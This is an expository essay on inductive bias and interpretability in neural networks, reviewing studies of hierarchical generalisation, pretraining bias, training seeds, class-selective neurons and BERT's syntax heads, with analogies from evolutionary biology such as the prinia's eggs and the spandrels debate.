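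The researchers trained 50 models on the questions alone and 50 on the questions plus right-branching statements. None of them learned the hierarchical rule. When the statements were all centre-embedded, most of the 50 seeds produced models that learned it. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

The questions were the same in all three training sets and fit both rules equally well, so the difference came from sentences the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues attribute this to how hard the verb is to predict. In a right-branching sentence, the noun nearest the verb is usually its subject. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to keep track of one subject while it processes another, and representing the sentence as a tree is an efficient way to do so.

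A claim such as "Transformers favour hierarchical rules" is incomplete without a description of the training data. Architecture also matters, since most of the recurrent networks trained by McCoy and colleagues followed the linear rule even though their training set included centre-embedded statements to copy.

In the tense task, centre-embedded sentences can also be ambiguous, so Qin and colleagues could vary the share of these sentences in the training set. At 5%, most models scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and near chance on centre-embedded ones. As the share rose to 50%, most models came to follow the hierarchical rule on both types.

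The variety of sentence structures affected whether a model learned a general rule, while the proportion of centre-embedded sentences affected which rule it learned. The researchers again used questions with centre-embedded statements, but varied the number of different syntax trees among the statements. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures from their training data but not to new ones. With at least 50, they reliably applied it to both. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1% instead made the models consistently apply the linear rule.

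### The bias of a pretrained model

The networks in both studies started from random weights, but most language models are now pretrained on a large body of text before any fine-tuning. The starting weights are part of a training procedure, so fine-tuning from two different pretrained models is two procedures even if everything else is the same. An ambiguous fine-tuning task measures the bias in later learning that comes from one set of pretrained weights. To find out what pretraining itself tends to produce, researchers need several pretraining runs with different seeds.

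Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, examined how this bias changes with the amount of pretraining text. They used RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, and pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from one million to one billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa model, which had been pretrained on about 30 billion words.

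Each of their 20 ambiguous tasks paired a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". In training, every positive example had both features and every negative example had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two, and its correct label was positive if it had the linguistic feature. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the correct labels. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface feature. A model that follows the linguistic feature on 75% of the items in each class scores 0.5.

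Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words showed a fairly consistent linguistic bias, and even this model followed the surface rule much of the time. The others mostly followed surface rules, although they had learned the linguistic features. Warstadt and colleagues tested whether the models had learned each feature by using control tasks in which only that feature predicted the label. Nearly all the models did well on these tasks, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the four linguistic features. The researchers left out any comparison that involved a feature whose control task a model had failed. The models therefore needed much less pretraining data to represent linguistic features than to develop a tendency to use them.

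Two models that follow the surface rule can differ in how much evidence it takes to switch them to the linguistic rule. To measure this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small part of the fine-tuning set with examples that contradicted the surface rule. The models pretrained on one billion words generally switched when the share of such examples rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never completely switched.

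The comparison is least reliable for the largest training set. Only one model was trained on 30 billion words, and its text included news, web pages and stories that the smaller sets lacked, so it differed in more than the number of words. The linguistic bias is also an average over quite different pairs of features. Most models relied little on sentence length, even without contradicting examples, but strongly favoured rules based on capital letters.

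#### Features that are easy to extract

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, offer an explanation for why a model can represent a feature but not use it. They start from a known failure of BERT: after fine-tuning to classify whether one sentence implies another, it classifies "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the words are the same. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

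They hypothesize that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is how easily a classifier can extract each feature before fine-tuning. The other is how often the fine-tuning data contain the misleading feature without the correct one, since such examples are evidence against the misleading feature. To measure ease of extraction, they estimate how many bits it takes to send the feature's value for every example to someone who already has the model's representations. If a classifier learns the feature quickly, it takes few bits.

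In their simplest experiment, a small LSTM trained from scratch classified sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was the presence of the number 2. When the correct feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, at 360 and 290 bits, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the correct feature was that the first number equals the last, extracting it took about 398,000 bits, and the network kept making errors even when a large part of the training set contradicted the misleading feature.

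Listing the 200,000 labels directly would take only 200,000 bits, so 398,000 bits is not a true minimum. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting by classifiers that had seen few examples. The figure can still be used to rank the features by difficulty, and the hypothesis depends only on that ranking.

They also fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and three other language models on 20 sets of English sentences, and again found significant correlations between the two quantities and the models' behaviour. Their work may explain the gap that Warstadt and colleagues found. A control task shows only whether a model can learn a feature, so a model could pass it even if the competing surface feature was far easier to extract.

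In an online summary, Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown a causal relationship between how easy a feature is to extract and how much a model relies on it. They suggest that one could train a model on an intermediate task to change how easy a feature is to extract, then check whether the fine-tuned model relies on that feature more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the hypothesis to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled answers and, as its title indicates, finds a similar bias.

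#### From orbits to forces

Pretrained models can also make excellent predictions without extrapolating as their designers hope. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planetary orbits in ten million solar systems and trained a Transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. This accuracy doesn't establish that the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, because orbits can be predicted accurately without it. Johannes Kepler did so from geometric patterns, decades before Isaac Newton explained those patterns by forces.

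The researchers therefore treated the pretrained model as a learner and studied how it extrapolated from small amounts of new data. They built 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of a solar system's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. They fine-tuned the model on each dataset and compared its predictions for other inputs. Many functions can fit a small dataset, so no single extrapolation is correct. But a model that extrapolates from the state should give similar predictions for two inputs with nearly the same state, whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. The orbit model often gave different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

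In a further test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force between each planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When they repeated the test with a comparison model given the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

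The force result may overstate the failure. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, but the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. The positions may have contained too little information about the masses for any learner to work out the force, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly.

This objection doesn't apply to the board game Othello, where the moves so far determine the board. Vafa and colleagues pretrained models to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them on arbitrary functions of the board. They scored the models on two properties, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. The pretrained Transformer scored 0.70 for treating different move sequences alike when they lead to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same architecture without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. For the four other architectures, pretraining raised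 the first score and lowered the second.

The pretrained models were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. A model can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart, so the training task was consistent with learning either the whole board or only as much of it as the next move requires. The fine-tuning results fit the second possibility better.

### Why seeds matter

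If rule B has probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all follow rule A is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 25 runs, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.11, so even if all 25 follow A, B could have a probability of up to about 11% at 95% confidence. The limit is about 6% for 50 runs and 3% for 100. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained three models on each amount of text, and the limit for three runs is 63%.

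Training with more seeds also shows whether a typical result exists. The SRN with content-based attention had a median score of 0.64 on questions, but individual runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, so a laboratory that trained only one network could have reported either rule.

An average over training runs can even describe a model that training never produces. Qin and colleagues mixed centre-embedded and right-branching statements in different proportions and trained 50 models on each mixture. Some runs settled, and each of those models applied the hierarchical rule to either 0% or 100% of the questions where the rules disagree. If the settled runs split evenly, their mean is 50%, although no settled model applies the hierarchical rule half the time.

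In other runs, accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect while accuracy on the disputed ones kept swinging up and down. The researchers measured these swings by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change from one test to the next. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has an average change of 60 percentage points. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% in 150 tests has an average change of only 0.7 points, so it counts as stable. The final score of an unstable run depends on when training happens to stop.

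Qin and colleagues saw two clear clusters only after they excluded the unstable runs. Excluding those runs is fair when describing the runs that settled. But an estimate of the training procedure's bias has to include all runs, because the share of hierarchical models may be different among the settled ones.

#### Clusters of fine-tuned classifiers

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked such clusters to the shape of the loss surface. They studied BERT models with the same pretrained weights whose fine-tuning differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, some models relied heavily on shared words. Such a model might accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". Others were more sensitive to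 sentence structure.

To compare two models, the researchers mixed their weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and an equal mixture of their weights has a loss of 0.9, the barrier between them is 0.5. The researchers used the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models as the distance between them, and grouped the models by these distances. Although they measured the distances on ordinary validation data, the groups predicted how the models did on special test sentences that expose reliance on shared words. The sharpness of the minimum a model had reached, another common explanation for differences in generalisation, was a much poorer predictor.

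Saphra recounts this study in The Gradient. Juneja and colleagues used earlier checkpoints to show that the clusters were not merely early and late stages of one path. They ran this check on models they had fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, and only for a limited length of training. A much longer run might still have moved more models out of the poorer cluster.

Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhao and co-authors that found similar clusters. In that study, random variation produced clusters of models that generalised differently when training conditions were close to the threshold at which an ability emerges. The 2025 bracket study by Li and colleagues connects such differences to internal mechanisms, since the types of attention heads in a model predicted which rule it followed.

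Models from different training runs can also behave alike but differ internally. Biderman and colleagues describe research by Rivière and Trott in which the layers containing the attention heads most responsible for telling word senses apart varied from seed to seed. A training procedure might therefore reliably produce a certain kind of mechanism, but not always in the same place.

### What the order of learning shows

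Researchers also look for inductive bias in the order in which a network learns things. Refinetti and co-authors (2023), as summarised by Biderman and colleagues, found that networks trained by gradient descent first use differences between class averages. For example, one class of images might be brighter than another. The networks next use covariance, which describes how pairs of features vary together, and only later relations among three or more features. This tendency is called distributional simplicity bias.

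Belrose and co-authors (2024) extended the result to real data, where they found U-shaped loss curves. Such curves would be expected on inputs that match real data only in their simpler statistics, because the loss falls while the network relies on those statistics and rises again once it relies on finer ones. Similarly, very early in training, language models' predictions resemble the overall frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of triples.

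This order may come partly from the data. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks might learn the most frequent patterns, and that the patterns in natural data, or in the data people choose to collect, tend to be simple. An experiment could test this by making a complicated pattern more frequent than a simple one. If the network still learned the simple pattern first, frequency alone would not explain the order.

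Even a firmly established order of learning doesn't show what the finished model will do. In matrix factorisation, the strongest component usually appears first and remains while training adds others, but in other cases a later feature replaces the earlier one. For example, a linear model might have to predict *z* from two inputs, one exactly *z* and the other 3*z* plus independent noise, where *z* and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights start at zero, the weight on the noisy input initially grows three times as fast because that input is larger. After 50 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, the noisy input accounts for about 86% of the model's response to *z*. After 5,000 steps it accounts for less than 1%, because the model can reach zero loss only by relying on the exact input.

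In that example, the data eventually favour one input, but a model can also replace one rule with another when both fit the training questions equally well. Early studies concluded that Transformers generalise linearly in question formation. Qin and colleagues report that Murty and co-authors (2023) attributed this conclusion to stopping training too soon. With more training, the models switched from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, long after their accuracy on ordinary questions had stopped improving. Qin and colleagues trace the delayed switch to competition between data that encourage the linear rule and data that encourage the hierarchical one. Without this competition, their models learned one of the rules straight away. Because the length of training is part of the training procedure, two procedures that differ only in when they stop can have opposite biases on the same data.

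## Features whose apparent purpose is not why they exist

When a network replaces an early solution with a later one, parts of the early one can remain in the final weights. A researcher who finds such a part and identifies a possible purpose for it may assume that this purpose is why it exists. Biologists have argued about this kind of assumption for decades, and interpretability researchers have borrowed several of their terms.

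### The prinia's eggs

The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. European scientists thought these markings were camouflage. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra recounts how the naturalist Charles Swynnerton doubted this, because camouflage doesn't explain why each female's pattern is different. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in prinia nests and leaves the prinia to raise the chicks. Swynnerton proposed that the markings help a prinia tell its own eggs from the cuckoo finch's.

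The camouflage account was a **just-so explanation**, because nobody had tested it against rival accounts of why the markings exist. Swynnerton's account has since passed several tests, which Saphra takes from Nick Davies's book *Cuckoo*. Birds that parasites favour as hosts lay eggs with more individualised markings than other nesting birds do. Egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia than in Europe, where brood parasites have a shorter history. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs lose their intricate markings over generations.

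The islands come closest to an experiment because they have the same species without the parasites. But an island may also have fewer egg predators, in which case the camouflage account would predict the same loss. The strongest evidence would come from islands with egg predators but no parasites.

### Two meanings of "why"

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. He gave four correct answers. A cold air mass had arrived that day, and the shortening days had already made the bird ready to leave. The species had evolved genes that make it respond to such signals, and a bird that eats insects would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Mayr called the first two proximate causes and the last two ultimate causes.

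He thought many heated arguments in biology came from confusing the two. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any age, even when it's too young to live on land. The thyroid experiment shows what triggers the growth, but doesn't explain why frogs evolved legs. In a neural network, the weights and the input are the proximate causes of an output, while the training that produced those weights is closer to an ultimate cause.

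Mayr also pointed out that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", and that evolutionary biologists mean the first. Every feature has a history, including those with no purpose.

### Spandrels and the adaptationist reply

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their fellow biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each one. Their best-known example is St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where domes rest on rounded arches. They argued that setting a dome on arches leaves tapering triangular spaces where the arches meet, and that artists then decorated these spaces with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architects designed the building around them. Biologists now use "spandrel" for a trait that arose as a side effect of something else. Saphra mentions the human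 chin as a proposed example.

The paper started a controversy that was at times bitter, according to Steadman's *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that the example itself fails, because builders had other ways to support a dome and the architects may well have chosen this one for the good surfaces it offered for mosaics. Mayr had given a more general reply in 1983. He argued that biologists can hardly prove that a trait arose by chance, so they should test the possible adaptive explanations before they give up on selection, and that trying a second explanation when the first fails is ordinary science.

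The prinia example supports Mayr's reply, since the explanation that replaced camouflage was also adaptive. Gould never denied that selection produces adaptations. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, he describes his target as the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. The dispute is therefore largely about what to assume before testing. So for neural networks, "this feature is a side effect" is a just-so explanation until it is tested, just as "this feature is there to parse sentences" is.

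### By-products, vestiges and scaffolds

"Just-so explanation" describes an account of a feature. Three other terms describe features themselves:

- A **by-product** arose as a side effect and never served the function credited to it.
- A **vestige** was useful earlier in training and remains after its use has ended or shrunk. The markings of a host species that has just reached a parasite-free island are vestiges, and so is the human tailbone.
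- A **scaffold** is a feature that later learning depended on, whether or not the finished model still uses it. Saphra's example is webbing, which lets an animal glide before its descendants evolve wings.

A feature can be both a vestige and a scaffold if the model needed it to learn something and then stopped using it. To tell these cases apart, researchers can remove the feature at different checkpoints, or prevent it from forming, and measure the ability it supposedly supports.

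| Kind of feature | Removal at an early checkpoint | Removal from the finished model | Prevention from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Vestige | Ability falls | Little or no effect | Lasting harm only if it is also a scaffold |
| Scaffold | Varies | Varies | Later ability fails to develop |
| Feature still in use | Varies | Ability falls | Ability falls unless a substitute forms |

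Removing a feature to test whether a network uses it can give misleading results. If a network has two copies of a feature, removing one may have no effect even though the network uses both. Conversely, Saphra suggests that attention heads specialised in syntax could stop being useful but become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them still does damage.

### Where the analogy with evolution fails

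Saphra acknowledges in The Gradient that gradient descent is not literally evolution, and some of the differences affect these definitions. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, and a mutation spreads when its carriers leave more offspring. Gradient descent changes a single network and calculates which way to adjust each weight. In evolution, a useless gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one on the same chromosome. This has no direct counterpart in gradient descent, which treats each weight separately in its calculation. By-products in networks must arise in other ways, for instance because a weight change that improves the response to dogs also alters the response to wolves.

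Vestiges also fade for different reasons in animals and networks. A useless organ still uses energy, and mutations can damage it without harming the animal. A weight that has no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent doesn't change it. Only weight decay shrinks it, often slowly. With a step size of 0.1, a decay of 0.0001 and no momentum, the weight shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step and takes about 69,000 steps to halve. A feature's survival is therefore weaker evidence of usefulness in a network than in an animal.

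Training also combines two processes that Mayr's distinction assumes are separate. It builds the system, as evolution does, but within one individual, as growth and learning do. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a reassessment published fifty years after Mayr's paper, reports that biologists still widely accept the distinction but that its influence has been negative as well as positive.

Unlike biologists, who cannot rerun the evolution of the prinia without cuckoo finches, researchers who study networks can train one again from the same starting weights with one factor changed. They have done such experiments on a feature whose purpose once seemed obvious.

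### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. A neuron that responds mainly to dogs looks as if it exists to help the network recognise dogs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience. They averaged a neuron's activity over all the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, then

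selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Suppose a neuron's average activity is 6 for dogs, 3 for cats and 1 for cars. Then μ_max is 6, μ_rest is 2 and the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

The index doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds, since doubling all three averages leaves it at 0.5. It also doesn't measure everything a neuron's activity reveals about the class. With ten classes, a neuron whose activity is 2 for each of five animal classes and 0 for each of five vehicle classes separates the two groups perfectly but scores only 0.38.

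#### Removing the neurons

Morcos and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time in three trained networks and recorded how much the loss rose. (In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, each filter counted as one neuron.) If the networks relied mainly on selective neurons, silencing those neurons should raise the loss most. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet, silencing selective neurons raised the loss no more than silencing others.

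Depth could explain part of the negative correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while silencing did more damage in early layers. But when the researchers calculated the correlation within each layer, it was still negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones.

Later studies complicated this result. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, report that Amjad and co-authors confirmed it for single neurons, but that silencing many neurons at once suggested selectivity helps. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls the benefit mild. Zhou and co-authors found that silencing a selective neuron can lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

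Leavitt and Morcos also noted that ablation, however refined, can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Silencing a neuron in a finished network only shows what happens when a network that developed with that neuron loses it.

#### Training with less selectivity

To find that out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

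A negative α penalises selectivity. For example, with α = −1 and a mean index of 0.35, the penalty adds 0.35 to the loss, which the network can reduce by making its neurons less selective. The penalty applied to every layer except the output throughout training. The researchers trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting.

In ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was down to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Stronger penalties than α = −3.5 reduced accuracy progressively. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell 2.5-fold, and only about 2% when it fell 20-fold. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network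 tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

The penalty could have led a network to spread a preference for dogs over several neurons, none of them selective alone. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not merely shifted from single neurons to combinations of them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Those layers are next to the output, which has to separate the classes.

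These experiments show that image classifiers don't need as much selectivity as they normally learn. They don't explain why networks learn it at all. It could be a by-product, or it could have been useful early in training.

### The first epochs

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues looked for such an early use in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, trained on ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). They measured selectivity after each of 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network has four main modules, numbered 4 to 7 from input to output.

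Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6 it fell over the next few epochs and settled at around 0.2 to 0.4, while in module 7 it stayed at about 0.7. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers of a finished network are vestiges of early training.

A peak followed by a decline fits that conclusion, but a vestige must also have been useful once. The researchers tested this by silencing more and more neurons in saved checkpoints, either from most to least selective or in random order. In modules 4 and 6, silencing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, though the trend was less clear in module 5. Random silencing did roughly the same damage throughout training.

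However, silencing random neurons did more damage than silencing selective ones in all three modules at every epoch, including those when selectivity was highest. So although the selective neurons mattered more early in training than late, they were at best a minor part of how the network classified images even then. In module 7, silencing selective neurons did more damage throughout. There the obvious explanation seems right: neurons near the output respond to particular classes because the network has to name a class.

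#### Suppression at different times

Ranadive and colleagues then applied the penalty from 2020 to modules 4 to 6 (α = −20). Networks penalized from the start of training did much worse than networks without the penalty. When the penalty began at epoch 5, after the peak, accuracy was almost normal. Starting it anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 4 was also nearly harmless, so only the first epoch seemed critical. Extra selectivity in the early epochs also made the networks worse.

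We would expect this result from a scaffold, and it is much stronger evidence than the ablations. But two follow-up experiments weaken it. In one, the researchers applied the penalty for only the first four epochs. The network caught up by about epoch 20, whereas a network under the penalty for 60 epochs never did, so the usual early peak is not essential. Perhaps selective neurons can form later and have the same effect, or perhaps the network can reach full accuracy without them. Measuring selectivity during the recovery would help distinguish these explanations.

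The other experiment used the smaller networks ResNet18 and ResNet34. Selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7 of these networks, yet a penalty applied from the start of training still did more harm than one applied from epoch 5. Part of the harm may therefore be unrelated to removing a peak.

The penalty itself could be responsible. A network that spreads its guesses evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. If the average selectivity is 0.3, a penalty with α = −20 adds another 6. A term this large might disrupt an untrained network, but not one that already classifies well. To test this, one could impose an equally strong penalty on some unrelated property from the start. If that did as much harm, the loss of selectivity would not be the explanation.

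#### Do the 2020 and 2023 results conflict?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that penalising selectivity from the start of training raised accuracy, but Ranadive and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy. Most of the disagreement comes from the strength of the penalty. At α = −1, the penalty improved ResNet18 in the 2020 experiments but made little difference to ResNet-50. At α = −5, starting the penalty at epoch 0 was worse for ResNet-50 than starting it at epoch 5, and at −10 and −20 the gap was large. Leavitt and Morcos also found that penalties stronger than −3.5 harmed ResNet18. A mild penalty leaves some selectivity in place, which may be enough for early learning.

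Strength doesn't explain the result for ResNet20, which could lose nearly all of its selectivity on CIFAR-10 with only about a 2% drop in accuracy. If selective neurons are a scaffold for learning, that network could learn almost as well without it. An early shortcut may matter more on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes to CIFAR-10's ten, but the networks and the penalised layers also differed. These two studies can't show which difference mattered. Leavitt and Morcos also co-authored the 2023 study, so the two aren't fully independent.

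It also remains unclear why selectivity would help at the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late modules represent images very similarly during the first epochs, and much less so afterwards. They speculate that this is because the network is at first close to linear, which would let late layers pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. But the similarity would also be high if both modules were responding to something as simple as brightness.

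### Why some features dominate a representation

The order of learning can also make a feature look more important than it is. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input, each with its own output. They knew what each network had to compute, so they could compare a feature's role with its share of the network's internal activity.

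They measured this share as the proportion of the variance in a layer's activity that is predictable from the feature's value. In a layer with two neurons, for example, an easy feature might move the first neuron's activity up or down by 3, and a hard feature might move the second neuron's by 1. The variances would be 9 and 1, so the easy feature would explain 90% of the total, even though the output layer could read both features perfectly.

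In their simplest experiment, four-layer networks received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The finished networks output both features with perfect accuracy on new data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these results for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only around 5%.

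The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were improving fastest on the hard one. To separate the effects of learning order and difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

Much of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate signals, and each signal accounts for some of the variance. The researchers therefore counted all the variance that depended on any pattern of the hard feature's inputs. A large gap remained when the networks had learned both features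 together, but it vanished when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature had a slightly larger share.

Frequency also had an effect. Features present in 10% of the training examples took a smaller share than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In Transformers that output their features one after another, the earlier ones generally took a larger share at the output.

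The pattern has exceptions. ResNet image networks learned colour before shape, yet shape took the larger share when each image showed one object. With three objects in each image and only two possible answers per question, colour and texture again took larger shares than shape. Dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, gave the hard feature a slight advantage in some simple networks trained with the Adam optimiser. The shares in a finished network are therefore not a reliable guide to the order in which it learned the features.

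These shares affect what researchers find. Researchers often simplify a network's activity by keeping only the few directions in which it varies most, called the top principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two of them, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its answers for the hard feature were no better than chance until they kept at least four. The team could flip the network's answers for either feature, without changing its answers for the other, by shifting the activity along that feature's direction, so the network was using both. But a researcher who plotted the top two components would see two neat clusters and could easily conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

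A large share that began as a side effect of training order can also shape what the next model learns. The team trained new classifiers on the networks' internal activity to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Lovering and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models tend to use the features that are easiest to extract.

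## Needed by the finished model or needed in order to learn

A feature has **test-time necessity** if removing it makes the finished model perform worse. It has **learning-time necessity** if preventing it from forming during training keeps the model from reaching the same ability. In the last section, silencing class-selective neurons tested whether the finished network needed them, and penalising selectivity during training tested whether the network needed them to learn.

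Let *A* be a score for some ability, such as the share of grammar questions a model answers correctly. If *f* is the finished model and *f*₋F is the same model with feature F removed, test-time necessity means that

*A*(*f*) − *A*(*f*₋F) > 0

If *T*₋F is the training procedure *T*, changed so that F cannot form, learning-time necessity means that

mean of *A*(*T*(*D*, *s*)) − mean of *A*(*T*₋F(*D*, *s*)) > 0

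where both means are over seeds *s*. Test-time necessity is a property of one set of weights. Learning-time necessity is a property of a training procedure, so measuring it takes new runs with several seeds.

A weight can be necessary at test time without being necessary for learning, and vice versa. Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where both inputs always equal the target. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½). Setting *w*₁ to zero in the finished model halves every prediction, so *w*₁ is necessary at test time. But if *w*₁ is held at zero throughout training, *w*₂ rises to 1 and the model fits the data perfectly, so *w*₁ is not necessary for learning.

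Translation models come close to the reverse case. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) trained a Transformer with 144 attention heads to translate subtitles from English to Russian, then removed heads while training continued. With 28 heads left, the model scored 32.27 on BLEU, which measures how closely translations match human ones, against 32.4 for the full model. A Transformer that had only 28 heads from the start, in the same layers, scored 31.84. The other 116 heads were almost dispensable after training, but the model learned less well without them. Part of the small gap between the two 28-head models may come from the pruned model's longer training.

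### Attention heads that follow syntax

The best-studied case in language models is a set of attention heads in BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in a text. In a syntax tree, each word except the root has a parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "nests" is "builds" and the parent of "ugly" is "nests".

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a simple parser. For each word, they took the word that a head attended to most as the predicted syntactic partner, and compared these predictions with parse trees for Wall Street Journal articles. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at the best fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head hardly improved on a fixed distance (70.4% against 70.2%). No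 head parsed whole sentences well. The best found 34.5% of all links, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads in BERT and RoBERTa that tracked single relations, but none that could parse in general.

Together, the heads contain much more syntax. Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all the attention patterns and a vector for each word, and it found 77% of the links. The same probe found only 30% when all of BERT's weights except its word and position embeddings were random.

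Clark and colleagues describe this syntax as a by-product of BERT's training. They mean that nobody trained BERT to parse, which leaves open whether the heads serve a function. They also say that finding a head that has learned a syntactic relation is important even if the model does not always use it. They therefore do not claim that the finished model needs these heads or that BERT needed them in order to learn.

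In her essay on the prinia's eggs, Saphra sorts the evidence for such claims into six kinds. Evidence can be observational (from looking at a feature), correlational (from comparing models in which the feature varies naturally) or causal (from changing the feature), and each of these can come from finished models or from their training. Clark and colleagues' result is observational evidence from a finished model.

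### Interventions on finished models

Saphra cites another experiment by Voita and colleagues as an example of causal evidence from a finished model. They pruned only the encoder, the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, by adding a penalty on the number of active heads. On a harder dataset than the subtitles, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads. Heads that attended to adjacent words or followed syntactic relations were pruned last.

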